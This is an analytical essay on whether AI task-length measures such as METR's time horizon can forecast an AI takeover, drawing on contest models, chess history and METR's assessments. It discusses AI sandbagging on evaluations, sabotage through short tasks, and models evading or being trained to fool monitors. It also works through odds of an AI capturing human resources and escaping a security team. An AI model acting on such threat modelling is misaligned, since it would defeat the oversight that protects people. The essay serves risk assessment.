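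The law's sharpness depends on its assumptions, including that units can always find a target. If they fire blindly into an area, each side's losses also depend on how many of its own units are there to be hit, and a force of 1,000 that defeats 900 has 100 units left. Reinforcements can reverse the result. If each unit destroys a tenth of an enemy unit per month and only the smaller side is reinforced, then under Vandenbroucke's version of the equations, 11 new units a month are enough for the 900 to defeat the 1,000, although it takes them nearly three years. He also allows for wars that end politically, when one side's casualties reach the most its people will bear, even if it still has plenty of weapons.

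His model has few parameters but reproduces the overall pattern of shipping losses in the Pacific War fairly well. But counting units isn't always enough to predict a winner. Johnson and MacKay (2015) discuss the Wagon Box Fight of 1867, in which Crazy Horse outnumbered his opponents and had the advantage of surprise, yet the odds were against him.

### How long chess players and programs were evenly matched

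Chess has what most conflicts lack, a scale that puts both sides' strength on the same footing. On the Elo scale, a player who is rated $d$ points higher can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. This is Tullock's formula with an $m$ of 1, if we say that strength grows tenfold with every 400 points.

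In February 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue by 4 points to 2. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in October 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003. In June 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, by 5½ to ½. Deep Fritz then beat Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, by 4 to 2 in December 2006. Since then grandmasters have generally needed a handicap to compete with computers.

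The best players and the best machines were therefore close for eight years or more. Between the 1996 and 2006 matches, the machine's score against a world champion rose from 33% to 67%, the same change as in the $m$ = 1 column above. These were short matches against different programs, so the scores measure strength only roughly. Still, chess shows that a crossing can take a decade even when human players barely improve. It would have looked much more sudden if a single match of several hundred games had decided everything.

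Chess also shows why a forecaster has to measure both sides. Someone who knew how many positions per second the machines could examine, but not how well people played, could not have worked out when the machines would win.

### Would a contest with humanity be this decisive?

The table treats humanity as a single side of fixed strength facing a single AI. These assumptions are the most favourable ones for a sharp threshold, and there are several reasons to doubt them.

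People will have AI too, so their strength may rise along with their opponent's. Suppose people's trustworthy AI is always 80% as strong as the hostile AI, and people's own contribution eventually becomes negligible beside it. The ratio of strengths then levels off at 1.25. With an $m$ of 1, the hostile side's chance of prevailing never exceeds 56%, but with an $m$ of 10 it approaches 90%. A high $m$ could therefore make an otherwise tolerable lag fatal. But people start with nearly all of the world's computers, and if that let them run enough trustworthy AI to make up for the lag, they would stay ahead whatever $m$ was.

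The hostile AI may also have AI opponents that people don't control. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), applies the earlier point that dominance depends on the size of the lead to competing AI systems. Wu adds that rivals only need enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire than enough to dominate. Wu also notes that a leader has to keep its lead long enough to use it. The first atomic bomb, for example, came almost seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938.

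With more than two sides, Tullock's formula gives each side's chance of winning as its $A^m$ divided by the sum of every side's $A^m$. Suppose a leading AI has a strength of 2 and faces four opponents with a strength of 1 each. With an $m$ of 10, it wins 99.6% of the time if the four fight separately. If they pool their strength, they are twice as strong as the leader, which then wins 0.1% of the time. Having several AI systems in the world therefore protects people only if enough of them would act together on the human side. Wu expects rival systems to obstruct one another's attempts to exterminate humanity, but they could just as well agree to divide the world among themselves.

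Resources also limit how suddenly the balance of power can shift, because they usually grow much more slowly than software improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that countries can quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics is progressing too slowly for AI to manufacture them quickly. Lanchester's law supports this view, since a side with a tenth as many units needs a hundredfold advantage in quality to compensate. AI also depends on infrastructure that people maintain. Wu estimates that the Go program AlphaGo drew over 164,000 watts in 2016, compared with about 20 watts for a human player.

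However, resources can change hands faster than anyone can build them. If the human side has 100 units and the AI side has 50, and the AI captures 30 of the humans' units by hacking or persuasion, the balance becomes 70 to 80. Because each captured unit is both a loss for humans and a gain for the AI, the ratio of AI to human resources rises from 0.5 to 1.14. With an $m$ of 10, the AI side's chance of winning rises from 0.1% to 79%. Hirshleifer (2000) describes in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* how success makes further success easier in this way, so that one side tends to dominate in the long run unless the contest is fairly indecisive. Slow construction therefore delays a threshold only as long as people can keep the resources they already have.

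### Separate thresholds for knowledge and control

A plan to take over may also need trial and error. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a detailed version of this argument. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, distinguishes *intelligence*, which is how well a system picks hypotheses worth testing, from *knowledge*, which is what it can already look up, and *control*, which is the set of actions it is able and permitted to take. He expresses a system's practical competence as

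$$IKC + KC + C$$

where each letter stands for one of these quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term covers discovery, the second covers following known procedures, and the third covers the harm that sheer authority can do without understanding. With no control, all three terms are zero, however intelligent the system is.

Luuk sets separate thresholds for knowledge and control, and a system must pass both before it can cause a catastrophe. For a catastrophe to happen within a couple of weeks of a superintelligence appearing, the system must already have the knowledge or acquire it quickly, then quickly turn it into control and misuse that control. He thinks the system usually can't acquire the knowledge that fast if the plan requires a new physical technology. A drug, for example, takes days or weeks to synthesize and weeks or months to test for toxicity, and clinical trials take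 years. Better reasoning can reduce the number of bad ideas people test, but each remaining test takes as long as before.

Luuk illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent looks for productive hypotheses among unproductive ones. The agent picks the best hypothesis available with probability $\beta$, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction $r$ of the hypotheses are productive, it picks a productive one with probability $\beta + (1-\beta)r$. He compares a superintelligent agent, with $\beta$ at 0.9, to an ordinary one at 0.1. The superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast when half the hypotheses are productive, but 8.3 times as fast when one in a hundred is. It can never be more than nine times as fast.

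Luuk calls the result of his simulation a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff. On an easy task, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. Adding three useless hypotheses for every real one raised that to 7.5 times, but almost entirely by slowing the ordinary agent down; the superintelligent one took 13 steps instead of 12. An AI could therefore have a large advantage over people and still make slow progress. When tests were physical experiments that took 100 times as long as digital ones, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital scenario.

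The argument about experiments is persuasive for plans that need new weapons or new biology, but the simulation supports it less than it appears to. The ninefold limit is 0.9 divided by 0.1, so it follows from how Luuk defined the two agents. In the simulation, their intelligence doesn't let them design a more informative experiment, build a faster laboratory or replace a test with a calculation. The competence formula, $C(1 + K + IK)$, has a similar bias. Doubling control doubles competence, while raising intelligence from zero to its maximum increases competence by at most half. Luuk presents the formula as an accounting device and says the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems.

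Luuk also concedes an important exception for purely digital settings, where tests run at computer speed and in parallel, so a system could acquire the missing knowledge quickly. If it could also seize decisive control through software alone, the delay would disappear. A system could also act quickly if the means of catastrophe already exist and only an authorization procedure keeps it from using them. Luuk recommends requiring physical keys, approval by several people and compulsory delays. In his digital scenario, adding such checkpoints cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8. That is partly because adding the same delay to both agents' times shrinks the ratio between them. If one agent needs 10 days and another needs 90, a 40-day delay for both cuts the first one's advantage from 9 times to 2.6, but it still finishes 80 days earlier.

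Luuk's argument is about how fast a system could go from superintelligence to catastrophe, though he allows that this could also take months or years. Even then, the system could gain control suddenly. It might spend two years learning how a power grid works without being able to operate it, and then pass the control threshold on the day an operator gives it access, even if its intelligence has not changed.

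### The missing half of the calculation

Someone who has perfectly measured the AI side's strength still lacks the human side's strength and the value of $m$. Suppose the AI side's strength starts at 1 and doubles every year, and the human side's starts at 8:

| Human side's strength | AI side's chance reaches 50% | Chance first exceeds 10%, $m$ = 1 | Chance first exceeds 10%, $m$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
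| Stays at 8 | Year 3 | Already 11% at the start | Year 2.7 |
| Grows by 50% a year | Year 7.2 | Already 11% at the start | Year 6.5 |
| Doubles every year | Never | Already 11% at the start | Never |

The AI side's curve is identical in every row, but depending on the other two quantities, the AI poses a serious danger immediately, after several years, or never. Measuring one side's absolute skill, however precisely, wouldn't rule out any of these futures.

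Even with results from real contests, $m$ would be hard to estimate. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers rarely observe effort directly, so they use substitutes such as troop numbers or casualties, which leave out morale, intelligence and logistics. Effort also changes with the score. Basketball coaches rest their best players once a game is safely won, so one study of contest functions dropped every game in which a team led by 20 points or more after three quarters. The formulas are also nearly impossible to tell apart with realistic amounts of data.

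The lack of mixed results is an even bigger obstacle. We can estimate the relative strength of two groups only if each has beaten the other at least once. If one group has always won, the data fit better and better the stronger we assume it to be, so there is no best estimate. People have never lost control of the world to AI, and we can't tell from that record, however long, how close the contest has become. Exercises that pit AI agents against human defenders can produce wins on both sides, but the results apply only to the skill being tested and the defences used that day.

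## Whether task length can stand in for the ability to take over

Nobody can measure an AI system's chance of taking over, so people who assess new models have to measure something else. In 2025 METR used the time horizon, by way of an argument that puts a threshold on its curve. Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

1. A takeover requires at least one project that would take skilled people longer than some length *T*.
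2. A model whose time horizon is well below *T* can't carry out such a project.
3. This model's time horizon is well below *T*.
4. So this model can't take over.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But a horizon above *T* wouldn't show that a model could take over, just as seeing well enough to drive doesn't make someone a safe driver.

### METR's 20-hour limit

METR assessed two OpenAI models along these lines, GPT-5 in August 2025 and the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The abilities needed for a takeover seemed far off, so METR looked for two *precursors*, abilities that would make a takeover much more plausible. In *AI R&D automation*, AI systems speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise set off a rapid intelligence explosion. In *rogue replication*, AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people and keep them despite attempts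 to shut the systems down. METR considered the overall risk of takeover low as long as models had neither ability, though it acknowledged that there might be other routes to takeover.

A company can use a model internally before releasing it, so METR also had to consider what OpenAI might build next. For GPT-5, it considered further improvements no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, and thought them very unlikely to produce either precursor. On METR's January 2026 figures, the step from o3 to GPT-5 multiplied the horizon by about 1.8, and another such step would raise it only to about 6.4 hours, so the assessment covered a narrow range of future models. METR also recognized that defining future models by how little they improve is somewhat circular, so in November it asked what OpenAI could reach within six months.

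The November forecast was deliberately pessimistic. METR resampled its data many times, and for each sample it estimated how fast OpenAI's horizons had grown and how long GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was. It then projected that growth forward, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded. This gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the model's measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR believed that most other extrapolation methods would give less than 20 hours, and judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for a model to pose a catastrophic risk through either precursor.

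METR gave several reasons for thinking that 20 hours is too short. People who let an AI write their code still have to review, correct and understand it, which in some areas takes more than a tenth as long as writing it. In those areas the speed-up would stay below tenfold even if the AI wrote everything instantly, so a tenfold speed-up requires AI whose work needs hardly any checking. Rogue replication would require an agent to run complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators were looking for it. Agents also do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. METR mentions agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

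Models have since passed the limit, though it's hard to say when. METR changed its task suite in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half. Twenty hours on the old scale therefore corresponds to roughly 25 to 31 on the new one, depending on how much METR's later correction lowered horizons. The horizon reported in November 2026, about one work week, is longer than that. Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours in February, was probably still below the limit. Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, but it was too close to the ceiling of METR's suite to tell whether it had passed the limit.

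Once the task length of frontier models passed 20 hours, METR's 2025 reason for considering them safe no longer applied, but this didn't imply they were dangerous, because METR hadn't said at what level it expected danger to begin.

The premise about the model's own horizon can also fail, because a model might deliberately do badly on the test. METR therefore needed evidence other than the curve. It searched samples of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure and found none, though its monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it didn't verify, including one that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR had used both kinds of evidence for GPT-5, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that extending the approach to rapidly improving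 models would take considerable work.

METR argued in part that such an unreliable model probably couldn't fake its results convincingly. This argument would be circular if the only evidence of unreliability were those same results. METR answered that it was relying mostly on experience with earlier models, which is reasonable while progress is gradual but not after a sudden improvement.

### What METR relied on in 2026

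METR was already planning broader assessments when it published the 20-hour figure. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists four sources of evidence for these assessments: AI's real-world effects, capability evaluations, extrapolation, and information requested from AI companies. The time horizon contributes to two of these sources.

The resulting risk report, which METR published in May 2026, examined what AI agents could do inside the companies that build them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarizes the findings. Where progress is easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as reimplementing existing software, finding security flaws and making code run faster. They were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. Those skills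 distinguish Bostrom's strategizing superpower from ordinary competence at long tasks.

In November METR examined one of its two precursors directly instead of inferring it from a time horizon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal company data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

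In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure. They estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which would put them past METR's tenfold criterion. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. The two figures are compatible, since if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast.

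So far, METR's judgment that 20 hours was too short for AI R&D automation has held up. A year later the frontier horizon had passed 20 hours, but METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic at a factor of about two, far below ten. The two factors are only loosely comparable, because one describes how fast researchers work and the other how fast a company's models improve. The index also covers easily verified tasks and could overstate progress, as Infobae notes. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

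### Dividing a long project among many agents

METR's list of limitations describes the horizon as how much *serial* human labour an agent can replace. Companies, armies and research communities divide up projects far longer than any one member could manage. A group of agents with short horizons might do the same, in which case no individual agent's horizon would rule out a takeover.

Whether AI agents can complete a long project by splitting it into short jobs depends heavily on whether anyone can check each result. Suppose 2,000 hours of skilled work can be split into 400 five-hour jobs, and agents succeed at each job 80% of the time. If nobody can tell good results from bad ones, the chance that all 400 are right is practically zero. If every failure is obvious and the agents can try again, they need about 500 attempts and will almost certainly finish. This assumes that failures are random,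 since retrying won't help if the agents always fail at one essential job.

People have completed large projects in small, checkable pieces. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have made 82 documented improvements that cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Nobody had to plan it as one project, because each contributor could tell from the training time whether a change had helped.

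METR gave six AI models the same challenge, which was to improve on a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR used the results to calculate an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and people needed about $2,500 to gain one percentage point.

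Spending more money and making repeated attempts therefore did little to make up for a lack of ability, even on a task with a clear score. But the program was already highly optimized and the agents worked independently, so the test provides little evidence about what a well-organized team of agents could do.

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a rough limit on what agents might gain by pooling their abilities. METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical composite agent that does as well on each task as the best model for that task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR warned that this estimate is biased upward because it picks the luckiest model for each task after seeing the results. A real team of agents would have to know in advance which member to trust on each task, or be able to check its members' answers.

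An agent could easily check its progress on some parts of a takeover. If it tries to break into a thousand networks, it quickly learns which attempts have worked, and finding security flaws is among the long projects that agents already do well. Deception would be harder to check, because an agent that has lied to its overseers may not learn whether they believed it until they act. Somebody also has to divide up the project and revise the plan when pieces fail. If that planning takes 200 hours of connected thought, the time horizon still limits whichever agent does it.

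A model might also complete a project that nobody can divide, so "can't" is too strong a word for the second premise. With the slope used earlier, a model with a 20-hour horizon has about a 14% chance of completing a project that takes a person a month. Given ten independent attempts, it would succeed at least once 77% of the time. However, the curve is least reliable at such low success rates, and real attempts would rarely be independent. The 77% figure also applies only if failed attempts don't prevent later ones.

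Some routes to takeover might not involve a long project. METR gives the example of sabotage by agents that already work inside an AI company or another institution that relies on them. Undetected sabotage could weaken people's ability to prevent a later takeover, and an agent might carry it out through many short tasks that its employer assigned. METR left most of this risk out of its November 2025 assessment because it found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover.

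### Opponents, mistakes and unfamiliar domains

METR's original paper lists five systematic differences between the tasks in its suite and real ones, which Witkin quotes in his critique. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, and METR thought that coordinating or competing with them would probably make tasks harder. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

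Suppose an agent that is secretly working its way through a company's network makes one slip every two hours, such as an odd login, and always repairs it. On METR's tasks, the slips would only slow it down. If the security team has a 5% chance of noticing each slip, and shuts the agent out when it does, the agent has a 36% chance of finishing a 40-hour job. After about 27 hours, there is an even chance that the team has noticed a slip, however long the agent's time horizon is. If the team improves its monitoring and notices 10% of slips, that point comes after about 13 hours, but the agent's time horizon on METR's chart stays the same.

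METR scored its longer tasks for *messiness* to try to capture some of the difference between its tasks and ordinary work. According to Second Thoughts, these tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's results were fairly consistent across the levels of messiness it tested, which is some evidence that the trend applies to more than tidy problems. But a takeover would presumably be messier than writing a research paper, so applying the trend to a takeover means extrapolating far beyond the tested range.

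Horizons also vary between domains. One of METR's follow-up studies found roughly the same horizons in mathematics as in software. But for 2025 models, horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because the models see poorly. That gap may have narrowed since. If it still held, a 40-hour horizon in software would correspond to 24 minutes to an hour in visual computer use. At the recent rate of doubling, visual computer use would trail software by 19 to 24 months.

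A plan that draws on several domains can fail in the one where the agent is weakest. An agent with a 90% chance of completing the software part of a plan and a 10% chance of completing the rest has a 9% chance overall. But a capable agent will look for ways around its weaknesses, such as typing commands where a person would click or paying somebody to do physical work. Its weakest domain therefore limits it only where it can't find a substitute. Whether it can find one depends partly on how willing people are to sell their help.

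### Judgment tasks and research inside OpenAI

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment in METR's update of 20 November 2026. They had models score philosophical arguments, as well as design the evaluations that METR's staff judged useless. The models were worse than humans at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America. A program can't check the answers to either task, which also makes such skills harder to train. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. It is much harder to use for skills like choosing a research direction, where success may be ill-defined or take a long time to confirm.

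The failure at designing evaluations is stronger evidence if the models made more attempts. If they submitted three designs and all failed, their true success rate could plausibly be as high as 63%. If they submitted 30 and all failed, it would probably be below 10%. The result also depends on a demanding standard, since METR's staff design evaluations for a living. The philosophy task is in some ways more informative, because a person can assess an argument in far less than a week. An agent can therefore complete a week-long programming project and still do worse than people at a much shorter task.

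This is mildly reassuring for someone who hopes to avoid a takeover, because choosing between untried plans is more like assessing arguments than like writing a program that passes its tests. But a hostile system needs only enough judgment to beat the people watching it, not better judgment than METR's researchers in general.

OpenAI's breakdown of its in-house research tasks shows a similar pattern. Agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. On a curve of success against task length with a typical slope, tasks would have to be about 16 times shorter for success to rise from 25% to 79%. Length may explain some of the difference, if monitoring jobs are shorter. Even so, anyone predicting whether an agent will succeed would do well to consider the kind of job before how long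 it would take a person.

Success rates vary less across the broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. An agent that can't tell whether its work is finished would have particular trouble with a secret plan, because it couldn't ask its overseers to check.

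In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that horizon charts badly mislead people about real research. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates he criticizes were 33 times longer than agents' horizons inside OpenAI. He estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of a fast takeoff, was off by a factor of more than 100.

His estimates on METR's scale rely on a rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch AI's general capability index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The conversion would have to be off by about 25 points to account for the 33-fold gap, so errors in the rule probably don't explain all of it.

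Naam's comparison supports METR's 2025 argument more than it undermines it. METR treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in the real world, and OpenAI's figures fit that assumption. The figures also make a work-week horizon weaker evidence of danger. If the same 33-fold gap applied to the projects a takeover would require, 20 hours on the benchmark would amount to about 36 minutes of real work.

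Part of the gap arises because METR's scale is based on the times of people who work much more slowly than specialists and insiders. The insiders' time is more relevant to a contest, because a security team knows its own network. If the team had the same 5- to 18-fold speed advantage as the maintainers of METR's software, a job that counts as 40 hours on METR's scale would take it about two to eight hours.

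### A necessary condition, a sufficient one, or a correlate

People who cite a time horizon in arguments about takeover may mean that a long horizon is necessary for the ability to take over, that it is sufficient, or that the two are correlated. The evidence supports these three claims to very different degrees.

A long horizon can be treated as a *necessary condition* for takeover. This claim has known exceptions, but it was still useful in 2025 because models' horizons were so far below what a takeover seemed to require. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Multiplying that by four for help from other models, by five because a hostile system might accept a 20% chance of success, and by two for measurement error gives 108 hours, still less than a month of work. The same allowances turn a 40-hour horizon into 1,600 hours, or nearly ten months. These factors are crude, and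 they leave out projects that agents can divide into easily checked pieces. The argument still works for models with horizons of minutes, but anyone who uses it to reassure people about current frontier models now has to argue that a takeover would require a single connected project of around a year.

If task length is a *sufficient condition*, a long enough horizon shows that a model could take over. METR's findings are evidence against this for projects of days or weeks, because the agents that complete them are weak at stealth and at predicting adversaries. The claim is more plausible for real projects that last years, since these nearly always involve rivals, setbacks and other people, and a system that completed them would have to be good at dealing with all three. This argument fails for a benchmark whose long tasks are self-contained, because a model could reach a horizon of several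 years on it without facing an opponent.

The most defensible use of the horizon is as a correlate of other abilities that matter more, but the correlation is easy to overrate. Almost any skill that has improved since 2019 will correlate with the horizon, because both have risen over time. A better test is whether, among models of about the same age, those with longer horizons are also better at evading people's control. METR's 2026 risk report looks at means, motive and opportunity together. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach and finds that capability alone can't explain how loss-of-control risk varied across 13 frontier models.

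METR has tested how a model's horizon relates to its ability to evade monitoring. In its experiments, one model works on an assigned software task while secretly trying to complete another, and a second model watches for signs of this. Models with longer horizons were better at evading the monitor, but also better at monitoring. The monitor did much better when it could read the working model's reasoning. In a related experiment with science problems, this was largely because the model nearly always wrote down its plan for evading the monitor.

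Specific training could matter more than general ability. METR also reports that researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters directly against a monitor based on GPT-4o, which by one estimate is about 25 times as large, and the smaller model learned to fool it. A forecaster who knew only that time horizons had doubled would expect both evaders and monitors to have improved, but would have to test them against each other to find out which had improved more.

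## Changes that would show on the curve itself

A time horizon can reflect changes that lead up to a conflict even if it is a poor guide to who would win. AI that matches people on tasks of any length and AI that speeds up AI research both figure in takeover arguments, and either would bend the curve.

### A horizon with no upper limit

Suppose an AI could do any task that skilled people can do, however long it took them. Its success rate would never fall to 50% as tasks got longer, so it would have no finite time horizon. But a horizon that doubles at a fixed rate is still finite on every future date. Anyone who expects such an AI must therefore expect the line on METR's chart to jump at some point or to curve upwards, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

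The AI Futures Project's argument about meta-skills gives a reason to think the line could curve. A model that can run a one-year project may need little extra skill to run a two-year one, because both depend on the same abilities to learn, plan and recover from mistakes.

This argument gives no date for the bend. The line could stay straight until the horizon reached 80 years, which is longer than almost any project that matters in practice, and METR would run out of tasks long before that. The argument also depends on what it means to match people. In METR's original study, people failed about half of their attempts at tasks longer than a minute. An AI that failed as often as they did at every task length would also have a finite 50% horizon. The horizon becomes unlimited only if matching people means achieving whatever they can with enough time, attempts and colleagues.

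A reanalysis of METR's data compares models with people directly instead of using a fixed success rate. It fits one logistic curve to a model's successes and failures and another to people's, then finds the task length at which the curves cross. The model is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones. The crossing point reportedly doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon.

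Much of that difference may come from geometry. If the model has horizon $h_M$ and slope $\beta_M$, and people have horizon $h_H$ and slope $\beta_H$, the curves cross at a length $c$ given by

$$\log_2 c = \frac{\beta_M \log_2 h_M - \beta_H \log_2 h_H}{\beta_M - \beta_H}$$

When $h_M$ doubles, $c$ increases by $\beta_M/(\beta_M-\beta_H)$ doublings. With a model slope of 0.6 and a human slope of 0.43, that is about 3.5 doublings, close to the reported ratio of 3.6. A human slope of 0.3 would give two doublings, and a slope of 0.5 would give six. Nearly parallel curves cross far away, so a small change in either slope moves the crossing a long way. If the slopes become equal while the model is ahead, the curves never cross, and the horizon on this measure is unlimited.

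The result therefore depends on the slope of the human curve, which is hard to estimate. METR had few human attempts at long tasks, and some people may have given up because they were tired or thought the pay too low. Better incentives would probably raise their success on long tasks the most. That would flatten the human curve, move the crossing to shorter tasks and slow its growth. METR's testers were also new to the software they worked on, so a model that outperforms them might still do worse than the people who maintain that software.

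One advantage of the measure for arguments about takeover is that it compares AI with people. But those people worked alone on set tasks, and none of them was trying to stop the model.

### When each doubling takes less time

Suppose the horizon's next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

$$3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + \dots = \frac{3.6}{1 - 0.9} = 36 \text{ months}$$

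No real system would have an infinite horizon in month 36, just as no real system would have infinite capacity at month 18 in Bostrom's illustration. Something would interrupt the pattern first. But the sum shows how much a forecast can depend on a small change in the doubling time. The table starts from a horizon of one work week and a first doubling of 3.6 months:

| Change in each successive doubling time | Months to a horizon of 4 work weeks | Months to a horizon of about 80 working years | Months to an unlimited horizon |
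|---|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 7.4 | 57 | Never |
| None | 7.2 | 43 | Never |
| 5% shorter | 7.0 | 33 | 72 |
| 10% shorter | 6.8 | 26 | 36 |
| 15% shorter | 6.7 | 21 | 24 |

The choice barely affects forecasts for the next few months, but it shifts the date of an 80-year horizon by three years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, includes a parameter of this kind in its AI Futures model, and the model's forecast dates depend heavily on it. The full model is more complicated than the table because it also represents AI's own contribution to research. Thomas Kwa published a simpler version with eight parameters in February 2026. According to METR's *Notes*, a collection of its staff's rougher research, Kwa's version predicts that AI will reach 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

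Current data can't give a precise estimate of how fast doubling times are shrinking, if they are. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months gives a horizon of ten work weeks after one year, while a horizon of about 14 results if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered a 13-fold range, so one more model measured that imprecisely couldn't distinguish the two forecasts. After two years the forecasts would be about 100 and 1,400 work weeks, and the difference would be obvious if METR still had tasks long enough to measure it.

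Past data don't settle the matter either. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, fitted different curves to four measures of capability from 2023 onwards. On three of them, including METR's horizon, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But for each measure individually, several curves that keep getting steeper also fitted well.

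These two descriptions fit the same past data but imply different forecasts. If reasoning models moved progress onto a steeper straight line, the horizon will keep doubling at a new fixed rate until developers find something else as useful. If the curve steepens continually, each doubling will take less time than the last. *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's first suggestion of a faster trend since 2024 rested on only six data points.

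### What METR measured inside Anthropic

A bend in the curve is easier to interpret if researchers can find out what caused it. METR tried to do this for Anthropic in a November 2026 study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

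Besides data on its models and computing power, Anthropic gave METR headcounts, records of how much code its staff had written, and surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them. thezvi quotes METR's full list and its statement that Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. METR's main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On this index, the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 means that one year brings about as much progress as two years did at the old rate.

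Unreleased models made an important difference to the estimate. The Indian Express lists three whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models. The internal results make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the old rate. thezvi writes that somebody could argue this from the public models alone.

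The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks part of the rise was a single jump. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that allowing for this gain reduces the acceleration to a factor of about 1.4. For example, if scores used to rise by 10 points a year and have just risen by 19, but five of those points came from one unusually large run, the underlying rate is 14 a year.

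METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but this doesn't fully answer Ord. Compute grows in jumps, so a large run that happens to fall just after October 2025 raises the slope after that date even if compute is growing at its usual rate over several years. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies instead that the public scores were not METR's main evidence. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't judge how much weight that evidence deserves.

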